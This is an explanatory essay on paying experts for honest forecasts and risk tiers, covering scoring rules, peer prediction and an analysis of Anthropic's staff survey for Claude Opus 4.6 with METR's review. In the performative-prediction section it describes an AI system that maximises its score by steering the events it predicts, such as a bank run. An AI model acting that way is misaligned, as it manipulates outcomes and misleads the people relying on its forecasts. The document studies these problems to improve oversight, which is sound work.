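With a threshold of 10%, a weight of $1,000 and a benefit of $50, she switches at 15%. The risk-averse evaluator also switched at 15%, so the principal can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the cause is risk aversion or the benefit.

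To keep the shift below one percentage point, the weight must be more than 100 times the benefit, so more than $5,000 here. For a benefit of $10,000, it must be more than $1 million. If the benefit is above w(1 − t), which is $900 in the example, she answers "low" even when she is certain that the event will happen. When the threshold is low, a smaller benefit in the other direction is enough to override her judgement. If "high" is worth more than $100 to her, perhaps because it brings her team more work, she answers "high" even when she is certain that the event will not happen.

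Raising the weight also makes the effect of risk aversion worse. At a weight of $5,000, the evaluator with θ = 0.001 has a threshold of 40%, even without an outside stake.

The principal can instead subtract the evaluator's benefit from her payment. If "low" pays $50 rather than $100, her total gain from "low" is $100 again and her threshold returns to 10%. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proves that a payment makes honesty optimal for an expert with a stake if and only if it is a proper scoring rule minus whatever she gains from the decision that her report brings about. In the paper's example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner.

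The deduction can make the expert unwilling to take part. If she expects the principal to choose her favourite option without any advice, she may do better by staying silent. To make sure she has no reason to stay silent, whatever she expects, the principal has to pay enough that honest reporting leaves her at least as well off, on average, as her favourite decision would. Boutilier concludes that principals should look for experts who have little stake in the decision, who want much the same outcome as the principal, or who can be required to report.

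The principal also has to know the stake. If she deducts an estimate of it, only the error in that estimate shifts the threshold. Suppose she knows that the benefit is between $40 and $60 and deducts $50. The error is at most $10, so with a weight of $1,000 the threshold moves by at most one percentage point. Without the deduction, a benefit of $60 would require a weight of $6,000 to keep the shift that small. Boutilier derives a similar bound for reported probabilities, in which the misreport is at most a multiple of the uncertainty about the stake divided by the strength of the penalty. He also shows that the penalty needs to be strong only near the beliefs where the principal's decision changes, and a payment for tiers concentrates its incentives near those beliefs.

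Keeping the decision policy secret helps less. It weakens an expert's incentive to shade her report, but doesn't remove it if she can guess roughly where the threshold lies.

### Verdicts that change the outcome

Boutilier assumes that the decision has no effect on the event, but a warning about an AI model is often meant to prevent the event. Suppose the chance of a break-in is 20% without safeguards and 1% with them, and a verdict of "high" triggers the safeguards. If the boundary is 10%, the boundary weight is 1 and "low" pays zero, the expected payment for "high" is 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09, so the evaluator does better by answering "low".

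The risk is 1% after a verdict of "high" and 20% after a verdict of "low", so neither verdict matches the risk that follows it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a similar case in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads to social distancing, which prevents the rise. In their simplified version, no forecast can be correct. They propose asking for a forecast under each possible response, such as the number of infections with distancing and without it. They prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

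The question should therefore be whether the risk *without safeguards* is above 10%. This makes clear which answer is honest, but the payment still doesn't reliably reward that answer. The outcome after "high" reflects the risk with safeguards, so the expected payment for answering "high" would be positive only if that risk were above 10%.

The principal can fix the payment by adjusting the term that depends only on the outcome. For example, "high" can pay zero whatever happens, while "low" pays 0.1 if there is no break-in and −0.9 if there is one.

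| Payment scheme | Expected payment for "low" (risk stays at 20%) | Expected payment for "high" (risk falls to 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" pays a fixed amount | 0 | −0.09 |
| "High" pays a fixed amount | −0.10 | 0 |

Under the new scheme, the payment depends on the outcome only if the evaluator answers "low", in which case there are no safeguards. The expected payment for "low" is 10% minus the risk without safeguards, so she answers "high" exactly when that risk is above 10%. In earlier examples, the choice between the two schemes didn't matter to a risk-neutral evaluator because her answer didn't affect the outcome.

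Under the new scheme, an evaluator who has done no work can answer "high" without being detected, and risk aversion makes the fixed payment more attractive. The scheme also fails with three tiers if "moderate" triggers its own safeguards. The principal then observes the risk without safeguards only after "low", so she cannot reward the evaluator for distinguishing "moderate" from "high" unless she knows how much each set of safeguards reduces the risk.

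Another remedy is to score the verdict against the result of a capability test instead of later harm. The evaluator predicts, for example, whether the model will complete a simulated break-in during a standard test that takes place whatever she says. Her verdict no longer affects the outcome, so the usual payment works. But the principal must convert the threshold for harm into a threshold for passing the test. If a model that passes has a 30% chance of causing a real break-in and one that fails has a 2% chance, a harm threshold of 10% corresponds to a 29% chance of passing. If the first chance is only 15%, it corresponds to a 62% chance of passing. The payment cannot correct a mistake in this conversion.

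The principal can also randomise whether she acts on the verdict. Frongillo and Kash describe a general model of this kind, due to Chen and Kash, in which the report determines the probability of each action and the payment depends on both the action and the outcome. Suppose she ignores 5% of "high" verdicts, chosen at random, and leaves the safeguards off. She pays for "high" only in those cases and multiplies the payment by 20, so that it is 18 if a break-in happens and −2 if it does not. At a risk of 20%, the expected payment for "high" is

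0.05 × (0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 2) = 0.10,

which is what it would be if the verdict had no effect.

This method exposes people to avoidable harm. If the principal leaves the safeguards off after 5% of "high" verdicts, and doing so raises the risk of a break-in by 19 percentage points, there will be about one additional break-in for every 105 "high" verdicts. She must actually be willing to leave them off, because the evaluator has no reason to care about a case that never arises. The principal could ignore fewer verdicts, but she would have to increase the payments in proportion to keep the incentive the same. If her budget is fixed, the incentive shrinks.

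A principal who mainly wants good decisions can charge the evaluator a share of the losses, as in the umbrella example. Boeken and colleagues call such payments *utility scores* and credit them to Oesterheld and Conitzer. Suppose a break-in costs 1 and the safeguards cost 0.05. Answering "high" then leads to an expected loss of 0.06 and answering "low" to one of 0.20, so the evaluator answers "high". This rewards her for choosing the better decision, which is not always the tier that the policy defines. If the safeguards reduced the risk only from 12% to 11%, the tier would still be "high", but the evaluator would answer "low" because the safeguards would cost more than they save.

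### Predictions that steer the event

A report can influence an event without triggering a particular decision. Suppose an evaluator publishes a probability of a break-in, and a higher figure attracts more attackers. If she reports 30%, the true probability is 30%. Each ten points she adds to or subtracts from that figure moves the true probability two points in the same direction.

If she reports *q* and then believes that the probability is *f*, the earlier formula for her expected payment under the Brier score becomes

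1 − f(1 − f) − (q − f)².

Since *f* now depends on her report, she can also gain by moving *f* away from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Her best report is about 23%, although after making it she believes the probability is about 29%. If the principal sorts reports with a threshold of 25%, the case goes in the lower tier even though the true risk is above the threshold.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report honest if it matches what the expert believes after making it. They prove that, for every strictly proper score, there are cases where the report with the highest expected score is not honest, even when only one honest report exists and the report's influence on the outcome is weak. If influences vary smoothly and at random, the highest-scoring report is almost never honest.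 In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

There may also be several honest reports. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Their expected Brier payments are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91, so the system has no incentive to choose 10%, which would probably save the bank, over 90%, which would probably ruin it.

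For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that make the best report arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided that the report's influence on the outcome is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. For an AI system, the training method also matters. If developers repeatedly retrain a system on the outcomes that followed its last predictions, and treat those outcomes as fixed during each round, training settles only on honest predictions. A system that maximises its score while accounting for its own influence has a reason to steer events.

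Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with audits. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. In the formula above, this removes the term f(1 − f) and leaves (q − f)². The principal cannot observe *f*, but can estimate (q − f)² from two independent cases that follow the same forecast. If their outcomes *y* and *z* are each 1 or 0, then (q − y)(q − z) equals (q − f)² on average. An expert penalised by this amount gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

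### When one question spoils another

Principals often ask for an answer and then for the respondent's confidence in it. Paying for the confidence can make a wrong answer more attractive. Suppose a correct answer to a multiple-choice question earns 1 point, and the Brier score for the stated confidence is multiplied by a number *k*. A respondent who chooses an option with probability *p* of being right, and reports *p* honestly, expects

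p + k(1 − p(1 − p)).

Suppose *k* is 2, and she gives the likeliest option a probability of 40% and has ruled out another option. Choosing the likeliest option earns her 1.92 on average, but choosing the option she has ruled out and reporting a confidence of zero earns her 2 for certain. When *k* is 1 or less, the expression always rises with *p*, so she does best by choosing the likeliest option.

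Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, identify which questions a researcher can pay for without such distortion. For a multiple-choice problem like this one, the question must concern the respondent's expected reward. The researcher may add an amount that depends only on the outcome, and may rescale the question separately for each answer. The probability of being right qualifies because it equals the expected reward. A price list also works because it gives the respondent a chance of winning a bet on her own answer, and that bet is worth more the likelier that answer is to be right. On a test with many questions, a researcher can ask how much the respondent expects her score to improve from one half to the other, but not how likely she is to score above a cut-off.

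A method that is safe for multiple-choice questions can distort risk tiers. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk at 20%, and the principal asks how likely the outcome is to "match" her tier, that is, the event happens after "high" or does not happen after "low". A price list with a prize worth one unit pays her 0.52 on average after "high" and 0.82 after "low". The two-tier payment with a weight of 1 pays only 0.10 more on average for "high", which is less than this 0.30 difference, so she answers "low". The Brier score would not cause this distortion, because it pays the same for 20% confidence in one tier as for 80% confidence in the other. Asking for the probability of the event itself is simpler, since it does not depend on the tier she named.

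Even when the questions are compatible, a risk-averse respondent may use one payment as insurance against losing the other. Pęski and Stewart therefore assume that the researcher pays only one of the two, chosen at random. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which people reported more accurate beliefs when told that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when given a detailed explanation of the payments. A researcher can honestly give that assurance only if neither question distorts the answer to the other.

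If the principal needs a question that fails the test, she can ask it about every answer the respondent could have given. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) call this the *counterfactual scoring rule* in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* In the multiple-choice example, the respondent would state the probability that each option is right and be penalised by the sum of the squared errors. The penalty is the same whichever option she chose, so even a tiny reward for the right answer makes her choose the option she thinks most likely.

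This adds a question for every possible answer, although Chen and colleagues show that the principal can ask fewer when some of the quantities follow from others. The method also needs an outcome that shows how every answer would have fared. An answer key provides this, but when a verdict triggers safeguards, the principal can't see what would have happened under the other verdict.

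## Verdicts that no outcome will settle

Safeguards can hide what would have happened without them, but many verdicts could not be checked against an outcome even if there were no safeguards. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives several reasons. Sometimes only the respondent can know the answer, as when a patient reports side effects. Sometimes the outcome is decades away, or would follow only from a policy that nobody adopts. Sometimes the outcome makes the payment worthless, so an employee who will be paid only if the firm survives has an incentive to say that it cannot go bankrupt.

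When no outcome will settle a verdict, the principal can ask two people and score each against the other's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this idea in 2005 and called it *peer prediction*. Lehmann recommends it only where no outcome is available, because payments based on outcomes make honesty optimal whatever other respondents do.

### Scoring one evaluator against another

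Suppose two evaluators study the same AI model separately, and each privately judges its capability to be "high" or "low". An evaluator who judges it "high" thinks there is a 40% chance that her peer will say "high", while one who judges it "low" puts that chance at 10%. "High" verdicts are rare, so even an evaluator who has reached one thinks her peer will probably disagree.

The obvious rule pays one unit whenever the two answers agree. The table compares it with a rule that pays 4 units if both answers are "high" and 1 if both are "low". Neither rule pays anything when the answers differ.

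| Payment for agreement | Answer | Expected if she judges "high" | Expected if she judges "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on either answer | "High" | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| | "Low" | **0.60** | **0.90** |
| 4 on "high", 1 on "low" | "High" | **1.60** | 0.40 |
| | "Low" | 0.60 | **0.90** |

Both kinds of evaluator do best by saying "low" under the equal payment, but by answering honestly under the unequal one. If *p* is the probability an evaluator gives to the peer saying "high", then under the unequal payment "high" pays 4*p* on average and "low" pays 1 − *p*. "High" therefore pays more when *p* is above 20%, a threshold that lies between the two kinds of evaluator's beliefs. This is the two-tier payment from earlier sections with a boundary weight of 5, except that the peer's report replaces the event.

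Honesty is optimal here only if the peer is honest too. Game theorists call this mutual honesty an *equilibrium* because nobody gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

The method also works only if an evaluator's own judgement changes what she expects her peer to report, a condition called *stochastic relevance*. If she expected the same whatever she had found, no payment based on the peer's report could give her a strict incentive to tell the truth. Frongillo and Witkowski give the example of a health survey in which people who take illegal drugs think that 40% of participants do, and everyone else thinks that 20% do.

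The difference must also be in the right direction for every evaluator. A specialist who finds a dangerous capability may expect nearly all her colleagues to miss it. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that her peer will say "high", she does best by answering "low". Lehmann makes the same point about a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label, where someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx".

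### Cells for beliefs about a peer

Frongillo and Witkowski proved that the equivalence with power diagrams also holds for peer prediction when respondents report only their own judgement. The points in the diagram are now beliefs about the peer's answer. A payment is truthful when the belief that goes with each judgement lies inside that judgement's cell.

Suppose there are three tiers, and an evaluator who judges "high" expects her peer to say "low", "moderate" or "high" with probabilities of 20%, 55% and 25%. One who judges "low" expects 60%, 30% and 10%, and one who judges "moderate" expects 20%, 75% and 5%. If every agreement pays the same, each answer's cell contains the beliefs under which the peer is most likely to give that answer, so the evaluator who judges "high" maximizes her expected pay by saying "moderate". Paying three times as much for agreement on "high" moves the boundaries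 so that all three beliefs fall in the right cells.

The principal must know roughly where these beliefs lie. A belief of 60%, 15% and 25% doesn't reveal which judgement produced it, so a payment that works for one population will fail in another. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) studies a principal who knows too little about the beliefs and asks only for the judgement. She must accept some dishonest reports, and the lowest limit on their number that she can guarantee grows logarithmically with the number of respondents.

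But the principal doesn't need exact figures. In the two-tier example, any payment between 1.5 and 9 for agreeing on "high" puts the threshold between 10% and 40%. Frongillo and Witkowski show that putting each boundary midway between the beliefs on either side tolerates the largest errors. Here, that means a threshold of 25% and a payment of 3. Honesty then remains optimal as long as each belief is within 15 percentage points of her estimate. With a payment of 4, her estimate of the lower belief could be at most 10 points too low.

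If all the cells meet at one belief that gives every answer some probability, their uniqueness result implies that once she has set the boundaries, she can choose only the payment's scale and a bonus that depends on the peer's report. She therefore creates the best incentive to investigate by scaling the payment up to the budget.

Suppose the budget is $1,000 per evaluator. If the evaluators are alike, the beliefs of 40% and 10% imply that one in seven will judge "high". With the threshold at 20%, an evaluator earns $1,000 for agreeing on "high" and $250 for agreeing on "low". One who investigates and reports honestly then expects to earn $36 more than one who says "low" without investigating. At the more robust threshold of 25%, the difference is only $29.

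### Asking for a prediction as well

A principal who doesn't know the beliefs can ask for them. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how the others' answers will divide. A proper scoring rule scores the prediction against the actual division. The answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so an answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted.

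Suppose everyone knows in advance that either 54% or 5% of a large group will judge a model "high". An evaluator who judges "high" gives the larger share a probability of 72%, and one who judges "low" gives it 10%. They therefore predict that 40% and 10% of answers will be "high", as before. If everyone answers honestly, the answers earn the following scores.

| Answer | If 54% say "high" | If 5% say "high" | Expected if she judges "high" | Expected if she judges "low" |
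|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.94 | −0.76 | **0.46** | −0.59 |
| "Low" | −0.45 | 0.07 | −0.30 | **0.02** |

Each evaluator expects people who disagree with her to underestimate how common her judgement is, so she expects to score better by reporting it honestly, even if she knows she is in the minority.

The guarantee assumes a very large group whose members share a *common prior*, meaning that they held the same beliefs before forming their own judgements. Their judgements must also be independent of one another, given the true state of affairs. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) explains that the scores then not only reward honesty but also rank respondents by the probability each gave to the true state, although the principal never observes that state. The common prior is the weakest of these assumptions. Lehmann notes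 that one could check it from the predictions, that no study has reported doing so, and that public data from related surveys show widely differing priors.

*Choice-matching* asks the same two questions but has a simpler payment rule. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues pay each respondent a weighted average of her own prediction score and the average prediction score of the other people who chose her answer. She earns nothing unless every available answer was chosen by at least one other person.

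A respondent's answer therefore determines whose predictions count towards her score. An evaluator who judges "high" and predicts that 40% of respondents will answer "high" believes that others who give that answer made the same good prediction, and that those who answer "low" predicted 10%. If the score is minus the squared error in the predicted share, answering "low" lowers her score by an average of (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, multiplied by the weight on the group's score.

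Choice-matching works in groups of moderate size, and some respondents can skip the prediction. It still assumes a common prior, and it needs people who give the same answer to make similar, though not necessarily identical, predictions. A respondent may also be tempted to join a group that she thinks predicts better. In a survey about occupations, for example, she could claim to be a labour economist. In such cases, Cvitanić and colleagues suggest replacing the prediction with another task that people with different honest answers would perform differently.

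### Agreeing on an answer that means nothing

Respondents can also earn money by agreeing in advance, or learning over time, to give one answer whatever they find. In the example with payments of 4 and 1, honest evaluators earn 1 unit each on average. Without doing any work, they could also earn 1 each by always saying "low", or 4 each by always saying "high". All three patterns are equilibria, but the two with a fixed answer are *uninformative* because the reports don't depend on the evidence.

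One reply, proposed by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, is to use many similar cases, rewarding two respondents for agreeing on the same case and penalizing them for agreeing across different cases. Suppose an evaluator gains one unit if her answer about a model matches her peer's answer about that model, and loses one if it matches her peer's answer about another model. Evaluators who always say "high" get zero, because they gain one unit and lose one every time. Honest evaluators' answers match 83% of the time on the same model and 76% of the time on different models, so they gain 0.07 units on average.

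This payment also sets its own threshold, because an evaluator does best by saying "high" when she thinks her peer is more likely to say it about this model than about models in general. If one judgement in seven is "high", the threshold is about 14%, and the principal can learn it from the reports. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, extend the power-diagram condition to payments that score each task separately. The cells must form a power diagram for every possible division of the peers' answers, and the diagram's sites and weights must change linearly with that division.

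The method needs cases that respondents regard as alike and treat in the same way, which a one-off verdict on a new AI system doesn't provide. It also can't detect when everyone swaps "high" and "low", because the answers agree exactly as often as before. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, in a large class of mechanisms, honesty can never pay strictly more than such relabelling when the principal doesn't know the common prior. They also construct a mechanism in which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, apart from relabelling, where everyone follows the same strategy. Cvitanić and colleagues are less worried about relabelling, because it takes coordination and gains the respondents nothing.

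Other designs make uninformative agreement unprofitable in a single case. Choice-matching pays nothing when everyone gives the same answer. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), respondents make predictions in turn, and their payments depend on later predictions. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same uninformative prediction, but it pays zero and honesty pays more.

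A few honest respondents are not enough to stop collusion if the colluders can still be matched with each other. Suppose some peers in the original example are honest and the rest always say "high". An evaluator who judges "low" does best by saying so only if at least 89% of her possible peers are honest. If the rest always say "low" instead, the threshold for an evaluator who judges "high" is half. If the principal knows who the honest respondents are, she does much better to score everyone against them alone, because colluders then cannot influence the reports that determine their pay.

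Audits work without trusted peers. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule keeps its incentives even if the principal applies it only with some fixed probability. She could ask experts whether each of ten studies will replicate and pay them for their answer on the one she repeats. As with the randomly ignored "high" verdicts, a larger payment can make up for infrequent audits.

### What respondents did in experiments

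*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism, with 1,988 players in 861 games. Players imagined that they were children who had each received a sweet from the same house. Every sweet was either an M&M or a gummy bear, and M&M's made up 20% of the sweets in one type of house and 70% in the other. Each player saw only her own sweet and told a clown which kind she had. Most games lasted 20 rounds, and after each round players saw a summary of the others' claims.

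In the first version, three players each earned $0.91 per round on average if everyone was honest, and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which all three always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while players settled on honesty in no more than about 5% of games. Making the two uninformative equilibria equally profitable did not help much, since players in 36% of games settled on claiming gummy bears, the more common sweet.

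Gao and colleagues then tried a payment for four players that removed the incentive to collude. Identical claims earned only $0.15 each, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of games ended in uniform claims, but none reached the honest equilibrium, and only 16% of players were honest throughout. When players instead received a flat $0.90 per round, two thirds of them told the truth in every round.

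The comparison favours the flat fee in some ways. The players paid a flat fee were alone and saw nobody else's claims, and telling the truth took them no effort, whereas an evaluator on a flat fee might skip the investigation. Repetition also gave the other players time to learn to collude. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that players saw only the payoffs and were not told about the honest equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have pointed out. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions another study in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem.

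Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have had more encouraging results, but most of them test the effect of telling participants that honesty will earn them the most, without showing them the formula. In one experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings. People asked hypothetically said they would donate 77%, or 47% if they were also told that honesty would earn them the most. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, concludes that such claims do make answers more accurate. But the claims would presumably have this effect whatever the formula, and they may be false, since honesty earns the most only if the other respondents are honest and the theory's assumptions hold.

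Weaver and Prelec came closer to testing the formula itself in an experiment where participants saw their scores but were told nothing about honesty. Participants had to say which names they recognised from a mix of real and invented ones, and they claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names as the survey went on. But Lehmann judges the evidence for these mechanisms too "sparse and weak" to recommend using them yet. He attributes this mainly to the mechanisms' complexity, since people can't respond to incentives they don't understand.

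### Letting a panel settle the verdict

The principal can also create an outcome, for example by announcing that five named experts will examine the model in a year and decide by majority whether its capability was "high". The evaluator's payment then depends on the panel's decision, so every result about scoring rules for observable events applies. Evaluators do not need a common prior, and they gain nothing by colluding with each other.

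The evaluator is now predicting what the panel will decide. Suppose she is 80% sure that the capability is high, but expects the panel to recognise a high capability only 60% of the time and never to call a low one high. She then expects a "high" decision with probability 48%. If the payment has a threshold of 50%, she should answer "low", although she thinks the capability is probably high. A principal who agreed with her about the panel could lower the threshold to 30%, because the probability of a "high" decision is 30% when the chance that the capability is high is 50%.

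The gap is widest for evidence that the panel will not have. Letting the evaluator present her evidence to the panel narrows the gap, but also lets her influence the decision that determines her pay. The principal should therefore fix the panel's members, question, evidence and voting rule before anyone answers. The principal also needs some reason to trust the panel, because paying its members for agreeing with one another would bring back all the problems of peer prediction.

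Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in 2021, in an experiment that Lehmann describes. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three kinds of payment for ten forecasting tasks. One group had no incentive for accuracy, one was paid by a proper score against the true outcomes, and one was paid more for better predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants scored against the panel were significantly more accurate than those without an incentive. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored against outcomes, and were slightly but not significantly less accurate.

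That panel's members had the advantage of earning proper scores against the true outcomes, which is impossible on an unverifiable question. Participants may also have assumed that the panel knew better than they did, in which case their best guess at the truth was also their best guess at the panel's forecast. An expert who thinks she knows more than the panel has no such reason to report her own view. In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams' median estimates were fairly close, but there was no outcome to check them against, so their agreement could not show that either team was right.

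## Capability verdicts from evaluators and staff

AI developers publish categorical judgements about their own models, and some of these rest on what employees believe. The best-documented case is Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability levels. A model reaches one of these levels, AI R&D-4, when it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

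Anthropic's teams test each new model and write a report, a separate team criticises the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide. The tests have cut-offs below which a model clearly lacks the capability, but recent models have reached most of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where the cut-off was 0.6. On another task, it sped up code 427-fold with an experimental set-up, where the cut-off was 300.

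In the model's *system card*, the document that describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic explained that it based its verdict "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

### The Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 technical employees it asked believed Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and *scaffolding* (the software that runs a model and organises its work). They said the model could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

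The system card's summary omits the question's probability threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same survey, gives it as "over 50% probability". An employee who thought there was a 40% chance therefore counted as not believing the claim.

Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either forecast an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding, so the result depends on how much improvement in scaffolding the question allows.

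The *Risk Report* uses the survey in a longer argument. If the model cannot replace an entry-level researcher, it cannot fully automate AI research. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it infers that the model cannot automate research in any key domain. It concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is "very low".

### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this argument in detail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. It published two versions of its review in May 2026. One assesses the *Risk Report* as METR received it, and the other allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

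The lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out that an employee who chose it could have meant any probability between 0% and 50%. It recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

METR also thinks the wording may have lowered the answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input for ruling in or ruling out ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards. The main question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers the wording and the small sample minor issues, but the width of the lowest option a significant one.

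Anthropic followed up with only the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR warns that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest", because the survey had asked about modest improvements to scaffolding and the *Risk Report* had dropped the word.

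METR doubts that staff can judge such questions accurately even when they answer sincerely. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers made it sceptical of people's reports of their own productivity. It is even more sceptical when employees must guess how much a model they have hardly used could improve with better tools.

METR nevertheless agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low. It bases this on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the *Risk Report*, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It also disputes a step in the argument, saying that progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

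METR's review was also subject to an outside stake, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

### What honest answers at 50% can show

Even if every employee had understood the question, answered honestly and felt no pressure, "unlikely" would still cover probabilities from 0% to 50%. An employee who put the chance at 0.1% would give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so any payment based on that answer would be the same for both. To support a verdict of "very unlikely", the survey needed a threshold near METR's suggested 1%.

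Asking more employees gives a better estimate of how many put the chance below 50%, but not of how far below 50% their estimates are. If 16 employees all put the chance at 45%, they all answer "unlikely", and their average estimate is 45%. (Multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake, because they are all judging the same event.)

Unanimous answers can be strong evidence if the principal knows how the respondents make mistakes. Suppose each employee answers "unlikely" 60% of the time when a model can do the job and 95% of the time when it can't. If all 16 judge independently, 16 "unlikely" answers divide the odds that the model can do the job by about 1,560. If they all repeat one shared impression, the 16 answers divide the odds by only 1.6, the same as a single answer. The survey doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

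Under the same assumptions, the five initial answers matter more than the other 11. If the employees judge independently and all five initial answers are left unchanged, the odds that the model can do the job rise by a factor of about 200. So a principal who relies on unanimity needs very good reasons for changing those five answers.

Following up only with people who gave one of the two answers can bias the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose that 4 of the 16 believe the chance is above 50%, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. One of the four then answers "unlikely", and three of the other 12 answer "likely". The developer sees six "likely" answers, talks to those six people and corrects the three mistakes. It ends up with three "likely" answers instead of four, because it never talks to the person who wrongly answered "unlikely".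 It could avoid this bias by contacting everyone, or by contacting a random sample of the people who gave each answer.

A developer might instead rule out a capability whenever a majority of staff answer "unlikely". That vote shows only which side of 50% the median belief is on. If nine employees put the chance at 49% and seven put it at 90%, the majority says "unlikely", although the average belief is 67%. The result is the same if all 16 put the chance at 1%. A unanimous vote of "unlikely" is more informative because it shows that every belief is below 50%.

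The median may also be the wrong figure for a safety decision. If the four employees who have used a model on long projects think it can do the job, the developer should find out why before letting the other 12 outvote them.

### Other surveys and substitutes

Anthropic had asked staff similar questions about two earlier models. None of seven respondents thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do a junior researcher's work, and its *System Card* (2025) placed it well below the ASL-4 thresholds. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that none of 18 respondents thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role.

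| Model | Date | Staff who thought it could do the job | Anthropic's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0 of 7 | "Well below" the ASL-4 thresholds |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 18 | Possibly not "very far away" with highly effective scaffolding |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 16, as reported after follow-ups | A "gray zone", with the margin unclear |

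Anthropic became less confident with each model, but the survey result stayed at zero. When a question has a single threshold at 50%, everyone's belief could rise from 1% to 49% without changing an answer, and a small further rise could then change them all. The survey gives no early warning of this, just as the tests became less and less informative once models reached the top scores.

The two surveys also had different kinds of respondents. Those for Opus 4.5 were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. So even a change in the count between the surveys could have come from the choice of respondents.

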